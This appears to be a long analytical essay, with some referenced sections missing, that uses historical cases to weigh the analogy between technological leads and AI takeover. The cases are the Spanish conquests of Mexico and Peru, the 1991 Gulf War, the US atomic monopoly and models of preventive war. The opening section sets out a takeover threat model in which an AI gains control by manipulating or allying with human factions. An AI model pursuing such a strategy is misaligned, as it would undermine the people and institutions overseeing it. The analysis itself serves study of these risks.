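Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. He captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca, Peru, in November 1532. His men killed thousands of Atahualpa's followers in a few hours, and none of the Spaniards died.

Kokotajlo treats these conquests as evidence that a small group with modest advantages can take over a much larger society. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, he accepts that local rebels helped the Spanish but denies that this weakens the comparison with AI, because an AI trying to take over would also find human factions to help it. An outsider could advise or manipulate one side in a war and end up in charge of both. His later essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), adds the case of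 Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 for Portugal. His forces were small, and the people they fought had cannon and were not especially vulnerable to European diseases.

Albuquerque's victories are good evidence that an invader can win without an epidemic. But he took ports that ships could supply and defend, and he did not conquer the large states of the Indian interior, so his victories don't show that an invader could do the same to an empire of millions.

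The Spanish nearly lost in Mexico before smallpox weakened the Aztecs. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan peacefully in November 1519 and took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. By the following summer the city's people had turned on the Spanish, several hundred of whom died in a single night trying to escape. Smallpox reached the city that autumn and killed a large share of its people, including Moctezuma's successor. It also killed many of Cortés's local allies, but unlike the Aztecs, he could get more men from outside.

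Cortés gained several shiploads of men, horses and gunpowder during the war, including most of a force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. One commenter under KatjaGrace's post was therefore wrong to claim that the Spanish won without reinforcement.

At the final siege Cortés had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous troops, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for generations. The Tlaxcalans saw this as a war between Mexican powers in which the Spanish were useful allies. Kokotajlo's reply is sound on who ruled Mexico afterwards, but the allies matter a great deal when judging how much a technological lead can do by itself. They joined because they hated the Aztecs more than they feared the Spanish, and a leader whose rivals all see it as the main danger will not find such help.

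Pizarro also arrived at a lucky moment. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother. The war began after their father died, possibly of smallpox that had spread ahead of the Spanish. Atahualpa came to Cajamarca with thousands of attendants, most of them unarmed. Nobody in Peru seems to have known what had happened to Moctezuma 13 years earlier. Seizing a ruler works well against a state in which everyone waits for his orders, but the ruler has to let strangers come close, and seizing him gets harder once word spreads.

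The Spanish did have a large technological advantage, and it lasted beyond the first surprise. When Manco Inca besieged Cusco in 1536, he had tens of thousands of men and some captured horses and swords. Fewer than 200 Spaniards, with the help of local allies, held out for months until relief arrived. Steel armour and cavalry let small groups survive battles that would otherwise have destroyed them, which gave them time to find allies and exploit their luck.

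Other Spanish expeditions had the same equipment and failed. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto led about 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States from 1539. About half of them died, including de Soto, and the expedition made no lasting conquests. In southern Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553, became skilled horsemen and kept most of their land for three centuries.

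The Aztecs and Incas were not in the same race as the Spanish, whose lead in metalworking and gunpowder had developed over centuries. The Aztecs tied captured swords to poles for use against cavalry, but they could not make steel or gunpowder before the war ended. Spain's technological rivals were other European states, and destroying the Aztec empire did nothing to stop them from building ships and guns.

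### The Gulf War of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. A coalition led by the United States began bombing Iraqi forces in January 1991, and its ground troops defeated them in 100 hours in late February. According to Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay Situational Awareness, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the lopsided outcome to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and uses the war as an analogy for what a lead in AI might do.

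Aschenbrenner's claim that the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers is true of Iraq's army on paper. But in 1992 the US House Armed Services Committee estimated that only about 183,000 Iraqi soldiers were still in place when the ground war began, because units had arrived under strength and more than 150,000 men had deserted. The coalition had several times as many. The committee also estimated that the bombing had killed about 9,000 Iraqis, which suggests that an estimate of 20,000 to 50,000 dead may be too high. Coalition losses were still very low.

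Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, tried to explain the coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He counted 240 coalition dead, fewer than one for every 3,000 soldiers and less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Better equipment cannot be the whole explanation, because coalition units with older equipment did not suffer much more than the rest. Many US Marines attacked in M60 tanks, a design from around 1960 that lacked the thermal sights and modern armour of the army's M1A1, and their losses were also very low.

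The coalition's equipment let it exploit Iraqi mistakes. Many crews piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand could not stop a modern shell, and it made the tanks easier to find. Iraqi units often failed to post lookouts far enough forward, so American tanks appeared without warning. At the Battle of 73 Easting on 26 February, one American cavalry troop destroyed 28 Iraqi tanks in about 23 minutes without losing a vehicle. In Biddle's computer simulations of that battle, American losses rose sharply if either the attackers lacked their best technology or the Iraqis avoided their mistakes.

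Biddle concluded that the coalition's better technology and its enemy's lack of skill had strengthened each other's effects. If better equipment and an unskilled enemy each halved an attacker's losses independently, together they would cut losses to a quarter. Biddle argued that the combined effect was much larger, because new weapons let an attacker exploit mistakes far more than old ones did. The same equipment would have helped the coalition much less against an army that knew how to hide and dig in.

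The coalition's aims were also limited. It wanted Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped once that was done, leaving Saddam Hussein in power for another 12 years. It did not have to fight through Baghdad or govern the country, so its losses are a poor guide to what complete control would require.

The relevant rival in this race was the Soviet Union, as with stealth. Iraq was not a follower, because it had bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union and other suppliers and was not close to building its own stealth aircraft or guided bombs.

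### What made these victories possible

The Spanish and the coalition had leads of decades or more. Ngāpuhi and the Haudenosaunee were only a few years ahead, in a weapon that none of the competitors could make. Buying guns instead of learning to make them gave them a big advantage at once, before their rivals had found a supplier. A leader that makes its own technology can at least refuse to sell it, but Ngāpuhi and the Haudenosaunee could not keep guns to themselves. They depended on foreigners for guns, powder and repairs, and those foreigners had every reason to look for more customers.

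Distance mattered too. Ngāpuhi could reach many of their rivals by canoe, and the Haudenosaunee could walk to Wendat country. The Spanish and the Americans came from much further away, but they had friendly territory next to their enemies. The American-led coalition spent more than five months assembling its army in Saudi Arabia while Iraq did almost nothing to stop it.

In all these cases, no outside power was both able and willing to save the loser. New France had little more than a thousand colonists in 1649, too few to rescue the Wendat. Britain did not yet govern New Zealand in the 1820s. No other overseas power could have reached Mexico in time. The Soviet Union could have made the Gulf War far more dangerous, but it had voted at the United Nations to authorise the use of force.

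None of the victors kept control of the technology permanently. France armed other Indigenous nations, who drove the Haudenosaunee out of much of southern Ontario by the end of the seventeenth century. The victory over Iraq in the Gulf War prompted the leaders of China, a more dangerous competitor, to reorganise their armed forces for high-technology war. RNZ reports that some historians think Ngāpuhi in New Zealand sought closer ties with Britain partly for protection against the southern tribes they had raided, which by then had muskets too.

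## Why did the United States not use its atomic monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb?

From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union was trying to build one. This makes the period a better test of how countries leading a technological race treat their rivals than the wars against the Aztecs or Iraq, who were never going to catch up. American leaders knew that the Soviet Union wanted a bomb, although most expected it to take longer to build one than it did. The United States had already dropped atomic bombs on two cities, so a general refusal to use the weapon cannot explain why it let the Soviet Union finish its own.

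### A very small stockpile

In 1946 American war planners proposed to answer any Soviet attack on an ally by dropping 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities, but the United States had only nine bombs. The planners had no reliable information about the stockpile and assumed it was large, according to the military historian Phillip Meilinger in *The Early War Plans* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012). In *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the political scientist Paul Avey gives the stockpile's actual size during the monopoly.

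| Year | Atomic bombs | Combined yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

The 170 atomic bombs in the American stockpile in 1949 together had less than half the explosive power of the single hydrogen device that the United States tested in 1952.

The air force would also have struggled to deliver atomic bombs. Until mid-1948 the B-29 was the only aircraft that could carry one, and only 30 to 35 B-29s had been modified to do so. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) counts just 22 in 1947. They all belonged to one unit in New Mexico and could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In mid-1948 all the assembly teams together could prepare two per day, so the 50 bombs the country had that year would have taken 25 days.

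General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for atomic bombing, in late 1948 and ordered a simulated attack. According to the historian Edward Kaplan, whom Avey quotes, no crew hit the target. Over 303 runs, only half the bombs would have landed within 10,100 feet (about three kilometres) of the target. A bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would have had little effect on a target that far away.

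### What the planned attack might have achieved

By early 1949 the planners had a more realistic plan, Trojan, which assigned 133 bombs to 70 Soviet cities, including eight to Moscow and seven to Leningrad. (Battle gives the total as 147.) The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, asked two officers each from the army, navy and air force to estimate its effect on the Soviet war effort. The officers, who included Harmon and Rice, gave their estimate in May 1949 in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*.

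The committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. The attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million, but it would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and it would strengthen most Soviet people's will to fight. The Red Army could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East, but it would then begin to run out of fuel because the Soviet oil industry would be among the worst hit. About 27 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War, ten times the committee's highest estimate of deaths from the attack, and their government had survived and won.

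Even this forecast was generous to the bombers. The committee had instructions to assume that every bomb would reach its target area and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. If bombing errors follow a normal distribution, the share of bombs that land within a distance *r* is

$$P(r) = 1 - 2^{-(r/C)^2}$$

where *C* is the circular error probable. With LeMay's result of 10,100 feet, only about 6 per cent of bombs would land within 3,000 feet. LeMay's crews got better with training, but they were nowhere near the assumed accuracy a few months before the committee reported.

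Harmon's committee called the atomic bomb the only way to do rapid and serious damage to Soviet war industry, and recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, though they thought nobody could firmly predict the psychological effects. The report is therefore good evidence that American commanders would have used atomic bombs if war came, but did not expect them to win it quickly.

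The historian David Holloway points out that the next emergency plan, Offtackle, incorporated the same conclusion. It called for about 6,000 flights and for dropping 220 bombs on 104 cities. In February 1950 Pentagon evaluators found that Strategic Air Command could support only a third of those flights. They also estimated that it would lose half its bombers in a daytime attack and a third in a night attack.

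### Western Europe as a hostage

The Soviet Union had no practical way to bomb American cities in 1948, but it could seize Western Europe. NSC 20/4, a policy paper Truman approved that November, estimated that the Red Army could overrun all of continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. Other American estimates were as short as two months. The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, while the British estimated in March 1949 that the Western powers could muster ten, plus some brigades.

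These comparisons exaggerated Soviet strength. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, argued in 1982 that many of the 175 divisions existed largely on paper and that half the army's transport was still horse-drawn in 1950. Avey accepts that American intelligence may have overestimated the Red Army but still thinks Western forces were too weak to hold Europe. Avey is probably right, since American planners expected to withdraw to Britain and the Suez area, bomb the Soviet Union for months while the United States mobilised, and then fight their way back into Europe. So a war to stop the Soviet bomb would have begun with the loss of the region the United States most wanted to protect.

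### The case for attacking

Some people wanted to attack anyway. In articles and speeches between 1945 and 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He thought it would probably give in. In a letter of May 1948 he conceded that the Red Army might devastate Western Europe before it lost, but thought the war would still be worth fighting. He later denied having held such views, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview, adding that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have their bluff called. Some scholars object that Russell was proposing coercion, not preventive war. That is true of most of his statements, but carrying out the threat if Stalin refused would have meant starting the same war.

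*Life* magazine's 1957 obituary of John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory and helped design the Nagasaki bomb, quoted him as asking in 1950 why people who wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow should not do it today. The quotation is second-hand, but it fits what is known of his politics. His reasoning is hard to fault if war is certain and the enemy grows stronger every year, but war was not certain, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought the one he had in mind.

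*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes several senior officers who reached similar conclusions. General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, argued that building a force intended to destroy another country is an act of war, so destroying that force first is self-defence. Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie advocated a preventive war fought largely with atomic weapons in a classified memo. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States revise its idea of aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs sent the recommendation to the White House with the relevant paragraphs in brackets because they thought only the president could make such a change.

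Other officers favored a more limited policy. LeMay told a meeting of commanders that the United States need not absorb the first blow, but that he did not mean it should "go out and attack Russia tomorrow". He wanted to strike once an attack was clearly coming, which would not have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb in peacetime.

### Unknown sites and the wrong date

To stop the Soviet bomb, the United States would have needed to destroy only the few plants that made the material for it, not defeat the whole country. But in 1946 those plants did not exist. The reactor that produced the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, in a closed town in the southern Urals, did not start working until June 1948.

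Bomber crews would have had trouble finding the Soviet bomb plants. A strike in 1946 would have come too early to destroy them, and one in 1948 would probably have missed them. According to Battle, the United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949. Its main source on targets was interviews with former soldiers in Germany, Austria and Japan who had fought the Soviet Union, and much of what they knew was out of date.

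American leaders also misjudged how long they had. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. Anyone who believed this had a good military reason to wait, because the American stockpile had more than tripled in a year. In terms of the first section's inequality, they overestimated *L*, the time the rival would need, while the United States was still building a usable force, which takes time *D*. The United States had nearly 300 bombs by June 1950, but the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb ten months earlier.

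### Truman's objections

Apart from these problems, President Truman disliked the idea itself. He wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", and his government punished people who publicly disagreed. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards Anderson told a reporter that, given the order, he could break up "Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week", as TIME's *Background For War* (1950) recorded. The head of the air force removed Anderson from his post, and Matthews resigned the following year to become ambassador to Ireland.

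The constitution was another difficulty, because only Congress can declare war and a public debate there would have ruled out a surprise attack. When James Forrestal, the defence secretary, forwarded the Bikini board's proposals, he noted that they would require legislation to redefine aggression and make it the president's duty to order atomic retaliation against an "incipient" attack, but Congress passed no such law.

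### Could the United States have stopped the bomb without a war?

A leader may also exclude a rival by denying it materials. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that by the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. This slowed the Soviet programme, which was seriously short of uranium, but low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control in the long run. The Soviet Union also found uranium in occupied Germany, which let it start its first plutonium reactor about a year earlier. It had spies in the American project too, and its first bomb closely followed the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

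In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own and run the world's important atomic facilities, including the mines. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union refused. *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper of April 1950, attributed the refusal largely to inspection, arguing that opening the country to foreigners was incompatible with the Soviet system as it then stood. An equally good explanation is that the plan would have let the United States keep its lead until the Soviet Union had given up any chance of closing it.

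Russell would have made the offer an ultimatum. The closest anyone in the government came to that was probably at a meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, when Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov did not stop stalling. Molotov deliberately took a hard line at the meeting to show that the bomb did not frighten him. Byrnes's remark was a single joke, so it is weak evidence of what a serious threat might have achieved. But to make a serious threat, the United States would have needed a force that could carry it out, and Soviet intelligence had a fairly accurate idea of how few bombs it had.

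### What the monopoly bought

Avey argues that the monopoly still made Stalin more careful. In 1945 Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan and dropped the matter when Truman refused. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past the agreed deadline of 2 March 1946 but left by May and did not return when Iran later went back on an oil agreement. That August the Soviet Union pressed Turkey to revise the treaty governing the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. It gave up after Turkey refused with American and British support.

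The monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and river routes to the western part of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone in Germany. It wanted to stop the Western powers from setting up a West German state. But it left the air routes open. Soviet forces could have jammed Western radar but didn't, and Soviet officials kept helping to manage the air traffic that was defeating the blockade. They also allowed a good deal of trade between West Berlin and the surrounding zone. Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted.

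In private, Soviet leaders took the bomb very seriously. Andrei Gromyko, a Soviet diplomat, remembered that the general staff feared what even 10 or 15 atomic bombs could do to the country's main cities. Six days after the full blockade of Berlin began, the leadership approved new anti-aircraft forces, mainly to protect Moscow. After the first Soviet test in 1949, Stalin remarked that if it had come a year or so later, the Americans might have "tested" a bomb on the Soviet Union.

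None of this shows that the bomb changed a particular decision. Avey acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American atomic response when they made decisions about Berlin. The United States sent 60 B-29s to Britain in July 1948, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb, and Stalin probably knew it. He had other reasons to avoid a war, including his ruined country and an American economy several times the size of the Soviet one. Holloway argues, and Avey agrees, that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force and also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak.

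The American monopoly made Stalin cautious in Berlin, but it also gave him a reason to end the American lead as fast as possible. After Hiroshima, he ordered a crash programme and told his scientists that the bomb would "remove the great danger from us".

### Was there a better opportunity after the Soviet test?

By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet Union probably had no more than ten bombs, and its bombers could reach the United States only on one-way missions. Judging by these forces alone, this was a much better time for the United States to attack than any during its monopoly.

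TIME set out the objections that September. Anderson might destroy the factories, but he could hardly destroy the finished bombs, which the Soviet Union would have hidden. TIME guessed there were between 10 and 60 of them. While the two sides exchanged atomic attacks, the Red Army would take Western Europe, which was worth more to the Soviet Union than everything the United States could destroy by bombing.

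The National Security Council had reached much the same judgement in a paper that April. It thought the American arsenal could seriously damage Soviet war industry, but doubted that even destroying every target would make the Soviet Union ask for terms or keep it out of Western Europe. It held that the United States could go to war only in response to aggression so clear that the overwhelming majority of Americans would accept the use of force, and it rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. The Council turned down preventive war even though it accepted the main premise of the case for it, that time favoured the Soviet Union, which it warned would be able to do grave damage to the United States by 1954.

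NSC 68 proposed that the United States rearm rather than attack. Marc Trachtenberg's article "A 'Wasting Asset'", which studies the years that followed, is named after the fear that American atomic superiority would not last. In *Making Grand Strategy*, Trachtenberg (1999) disputes the common view that NSC 68 was a defensive document. He argues that it aimed to build such a preponderance of power that the Soviet Union would have to retreat without a war. The government decided to rearm in late 1950, during the Korean War, but it took two full years to change the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office.

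The best American opportunity therefore came in about 1953, four years after the Soviet test. The United States had more than 1,000 atomic bombs by then, the Soviet Union had perhaps 100, and the Soviet air force still had very few ways to reach North America. The Soviet Union did not yet have a force that could survive an attack and retaliate against American cities. It could bomb London or Paris, however, and the Red Army was still in Germany.

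President Eisenhower considered attacking the Soviet Union first but decided against it. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of an endless arms race might force them to ask whether they had a duty to start a war at the best moment. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he never seriously considered it, but the letter seems to contradict that. He disliked what such a war would involve, and told his planners that there "aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". Dulles also opposed an aggressive policy, and by the end of 1954 the government had settled on a defensive one.

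According to an H-Diplo roundtable on his work, Trachtenberg believes the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars think. The examples of Anderson, Ofstie and Eisenhower's letter all support this view. But no president decided to start such a war, even when the balance most favoured the United States.

### The five conditions in 1946 and 1950

The table applies the five conditions from the first section to an attack meant to end Soviet competition in atomic weapons.

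| Condition | 1946 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Failed: three years left, too few to build the force and win | Failed for preventing the bomb; about four years left before the United States was badly exposed |
| Force | Failed: nine bombs and at most 35 suitable bombers | Failed: a severe blow, but no quick victory and no defence of Europe |
| Reach | Mostly held | Mostly held |
| Will | Failed | Failed |
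| Permanence | Failed | Failed |

Even a president as eager to attack as von Neumann could not have destroyed the Soviet Union with the nine bombs the United States had in 1946. By 1953 a lack of force was less of an obstacle, and the United States held back much more because its leaders were unwilling to attack.

Even in 1946, it is hard to separate what the United States could not do from what it chose not to do, because its military weakness was partly a choice. The country dismantled most of its wartime forces within two years of the war's end. In 1948 the services asked for $29 billion, and Truman held them to about half that, partly because he feared that visible rearmament would provoke the Soviet Union. A government determined to use its monopoly would have spent more on bombs, crews and bases from the start. It might have had the force the United States had in 1950 a year or two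 sooner, though still with no good way to defend Europe.

Getting bombers within range of Soviet targets was the smallest of the problems. Most other industrial countries were American allies or under American occupation, and none would have come to the Soviet Union's rescue. But the bombers needed bases in Britain, and a British government might well have refused to let them be used for an unprovoked attack that exposed its own cities to retaliation.

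Whenever the United States attacked, the hardest part would have been stopping the Soviet program permanently. Bombing could have destroyed reactors, but many of the scientists would have survived and known how to build new ones. To prevent a second attempt, the United States would have had to occupy or inspect a country of about 180 million people for as long as its government might want a bomb.

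## When do states attack a rival's programme before it succeeds?

Von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union early because he expected it to keep getting stronger. Political scientists have since worked out when that reasoning holds. They start from the fact that two states that fight over a territory damage it and themselves, so some peaceful division would have left both better off. Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), asked why states often fail to agree on such a division.

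One of his answers is the commitment problem. A follower that is about to become stronger would like to promise not to exploit its new strength, and the leader would often accept if it could rely on the promise. But no court can make a state keep its promise, and the follower will have reason to demand more once it can enforce its demands. Both sides know this in advance, as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, so the leader may attack while it is still stronger.

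Knowing more about a rival does not solve this problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, criticises models that explain war by what the two sides do not know about each other. In those models, a state that knew exactly what its opponent wanted would always give way rather than fight. Powell finds this a strange reading of the 1930s, when Britain became less willing to satisfy Hitler as it understood his aims better.

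### Powell's condition

Powell models two states dividing a benefit worth 1 in each period, which could be the yearly income from a disputed territory. State 1 is rising, like the follower in a technological race, and state 2 is the leader. Both value next year's benefit at a fraction *δ* of this year's, so the whole future stream is worth *B* = 1/(1 − *δ*). Either state can start a war at any time. The winner takes everything from then on, but the war destroys a share *d* of its value. If state 1 would win with probability *p*, then by fighting in year *t* it can expect to secure

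$$M_1(t) = \frac{p_t(1-d)}{1-\delta}$$

State 2 can secure *M*₂(*t*), which has the same formula with 1 − *p* in place of *p*. State 1 will never settle for less than it could get by fighting, and this limits what it can credibly promise. Peaceful bargaining breaks down if

$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)]$$

War follows when the rising state's gain in strength between this year and the next exceeds what the two states would save by not fighting.

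Suppose that *δ* is 0.9, which makes the whole stream worth 10, and that war destroys a fifth of it. The follower would have a 20 per cent chance of winning a war today. If the leader attacks now, it can expect 80 per cent of the 8 that would survive, or 6.4. Now suppose the follower is about to complete a weapon that will raise its chance to 70 per cent next year. It could then get 5.6 by fighting, so it will leave the leader no more than 4.4. That is worth 3.96 today. Even if the follower also gives up this year's entire benefit, the leader gets only 4.96 by waiting, so it does better to attack.

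If the follower gains the same 50 percentage points evenly over 20 years, the leader does better to wait.

| | Shift in one year | Shift over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's chance of winning next year | 70% | 22.5% |
| Leader's return from attacking now | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Most the follower can credibly offer | 4.96 | 8.38 |
| Left side of Powell's condition | 3.44 | 0.02 |
| Right side | 2 | 2 |

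How slow a shift must be to avoid an attack depends on the leader's patience. Powell's condition covers only one year ahead, but a leader that cares a great deal about the distant future will also count what it stands to lose by year 20. If it values next year at 99 per cent of this one, the whole stream of benefits is worth 100. Attacking now would bring it 64, and it could expect at most about 54 if the two states never fought, so a very patient leader would attack even in the slow case.

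For a patient leader facing a single sudden shift, Powell's condition becomes much simpler. If *Δ* is the rise in the follower's chance of winning, the leader attacks when

$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

In this model, if war would destroy a fifth of what the two states are fighting over, attacking makes sense only if the follower's chance of winning would otherwise rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, the rise would have to be more than 100 points, which is impossible, so attacking makes no sense however fast the rival is growing. This may be why governments that considered attacking a nuclear-armed rival have held back.

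In Powell's account, a state may also attack because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. Eisenhower made much the same point in a 1953 letter about an endless arms race.

An important limit of Powell's model is its assumption that a war settles the matter for good. An air strike on a reactor demands much less of the attacker than an all-out war, but the rival survives and can rebuild. If it does, the leader has to decide again a few years later whether to attack.

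### Suspicion and secrecy

In Powell's example, power shifts whatever either state does. Debs and Monteiro point out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, fast shifts come from military investment, which a state can choose not to make. If the leader could see every such investment, the threat of attack would deter the follower from starting, and there would be no war. When a follower can hide its work, it may hope to finish before anyone notices. The leader knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the programme exists.

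The more destructive a war would be, the more evidence the leader needs before attacking. With a sudden shift of 50 points and a war that would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, a leader would attack under the simpler condition if it thought the programme was more than 50 per cent likely to be real. If the war would destroy only a twentieth, a likelihood of about 11 per cent would be enough. A leader whose large military advantage makes war less destructive is therefore more likely to attack a country that has no programme. Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their example. The United States suspected that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme and found, after the invasion, that it had not had an active one for years.

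Leaders also have to judge how close the rival is to success. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2016) in which the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the fact that a rival is arming. That estimate can be badly wrong, as it was for the first Soviet bomb. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI may be even harder to judge because it cannot be counted like planes or missiles.

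### What makes governments attack nuclear programmes?

Nuclear weapons programmes are a good test of these theories because a bomb can change the balance of power quickly and governments try hard to hide the work. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They tested statistically which features of the two countries made either more likely.

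Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were much more likely to attack a rival's programme if the two had a history of violent conflict, if the rival's government was highly authoritarian, or if their foreign policies conflicted. They found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attacks. In 2020 Fox and colleagues re-ran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict. This rules out a calculation error but does not test the finding on new cases.

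Individual leaders have nevertheless given fear of condemnation as a reason for holding back. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute. Indian officials worried about international condemnation. In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor in Syria. Bush thought the air force could do it easily, but refused because an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would create "severe blowback". Such fears may stop an attack at the last stage even if they don't keep governments from planning one.

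The study's main weakness is that it covers few actual attacks, and most of those took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, a later summary of their work, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) count only two peacetime strikes since 1941. One of them, in 2007, falls outside the period the statistics cover, which leaves a single peacetime attack in the data. The study is therefore much better evidence of what makes governments consider an attack than of what makes them carry one out.

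### China, 1963–64

President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb more than most of his advisers did. According to Fuhrmann, the Kennedy administration considered sending saboteurs from Taiwan and even using small nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether the Soviet Union would help stop China or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested.

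By 1964 the United States had nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons and China had none, so the United States had the force it had lacked in 1946. But a State Department study that spring concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of an attack. The study also warned that the United States might not have found all the important sites, and that even a successful attack would only buy time. In September President Johnson's senior advisers told him that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. China tested one on 16 October.

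This fits Powell's condition quite well. China would need many years to build a force that could seriously threaten the United States, so the shift was slow. The Soviet Union, which shared a long border with China, faced a much closer danger and seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites during border fighting in 1969. China had been a nuclear power for five years by then, and the Soviet Union held back too.

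### Iraq's reactor, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied. Iranian planes had bombed it the previous September and done little damage. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, argued that Iraq would have used the reactor to make several bombs and then used them to destroy Israel. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

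Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Those who think it did can point to the loss of the reactor, which was the centre of Iraq's nuclear work, and to France's refusal to help with that work afterwards, which Fuhrmann and Kreps count as an indirect benefit of the raid. Critics reply that Iraq would have struggled to make bomb material secretly at Osiraq, since international inspectors visited it and French engineers worked there. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it to use a slower and more difficult method. Ten years after the attack, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

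The two sides disagree mainly about what Saddam Hussein would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. He had invaded Iran the year before and had obvious reasons to want a bomb, so he might well have started a secret programme anyway. But the raid led him to hide and disperse the work. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear facilities in 1991, it missed some of them because it did not know they existed. Iraq's defeat that year, and the inspectors who then found and dismantled the equipment, did far more than the Israeli raid to end the programme.

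### Iran, 2025–26

Israel attacked Iran on the night of 12–13 June 2025. The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* recounts that the targets included nuclear sites, nuclear scientists and military commanders. On 22 June the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant built inside a mountain. The fighting lasted 12 days.

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought such an attack was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a war. The attack did happen, but it hardly refutes their theory that past fighting makes an attack more likely, because Iran and Israel had already fired missiles at each other in 2024. They also doubted that bombing would work, arguing that Iran's facilities were too spread out, that some might be secret, and that Iran had enough experts to rebuild whatever it lost.

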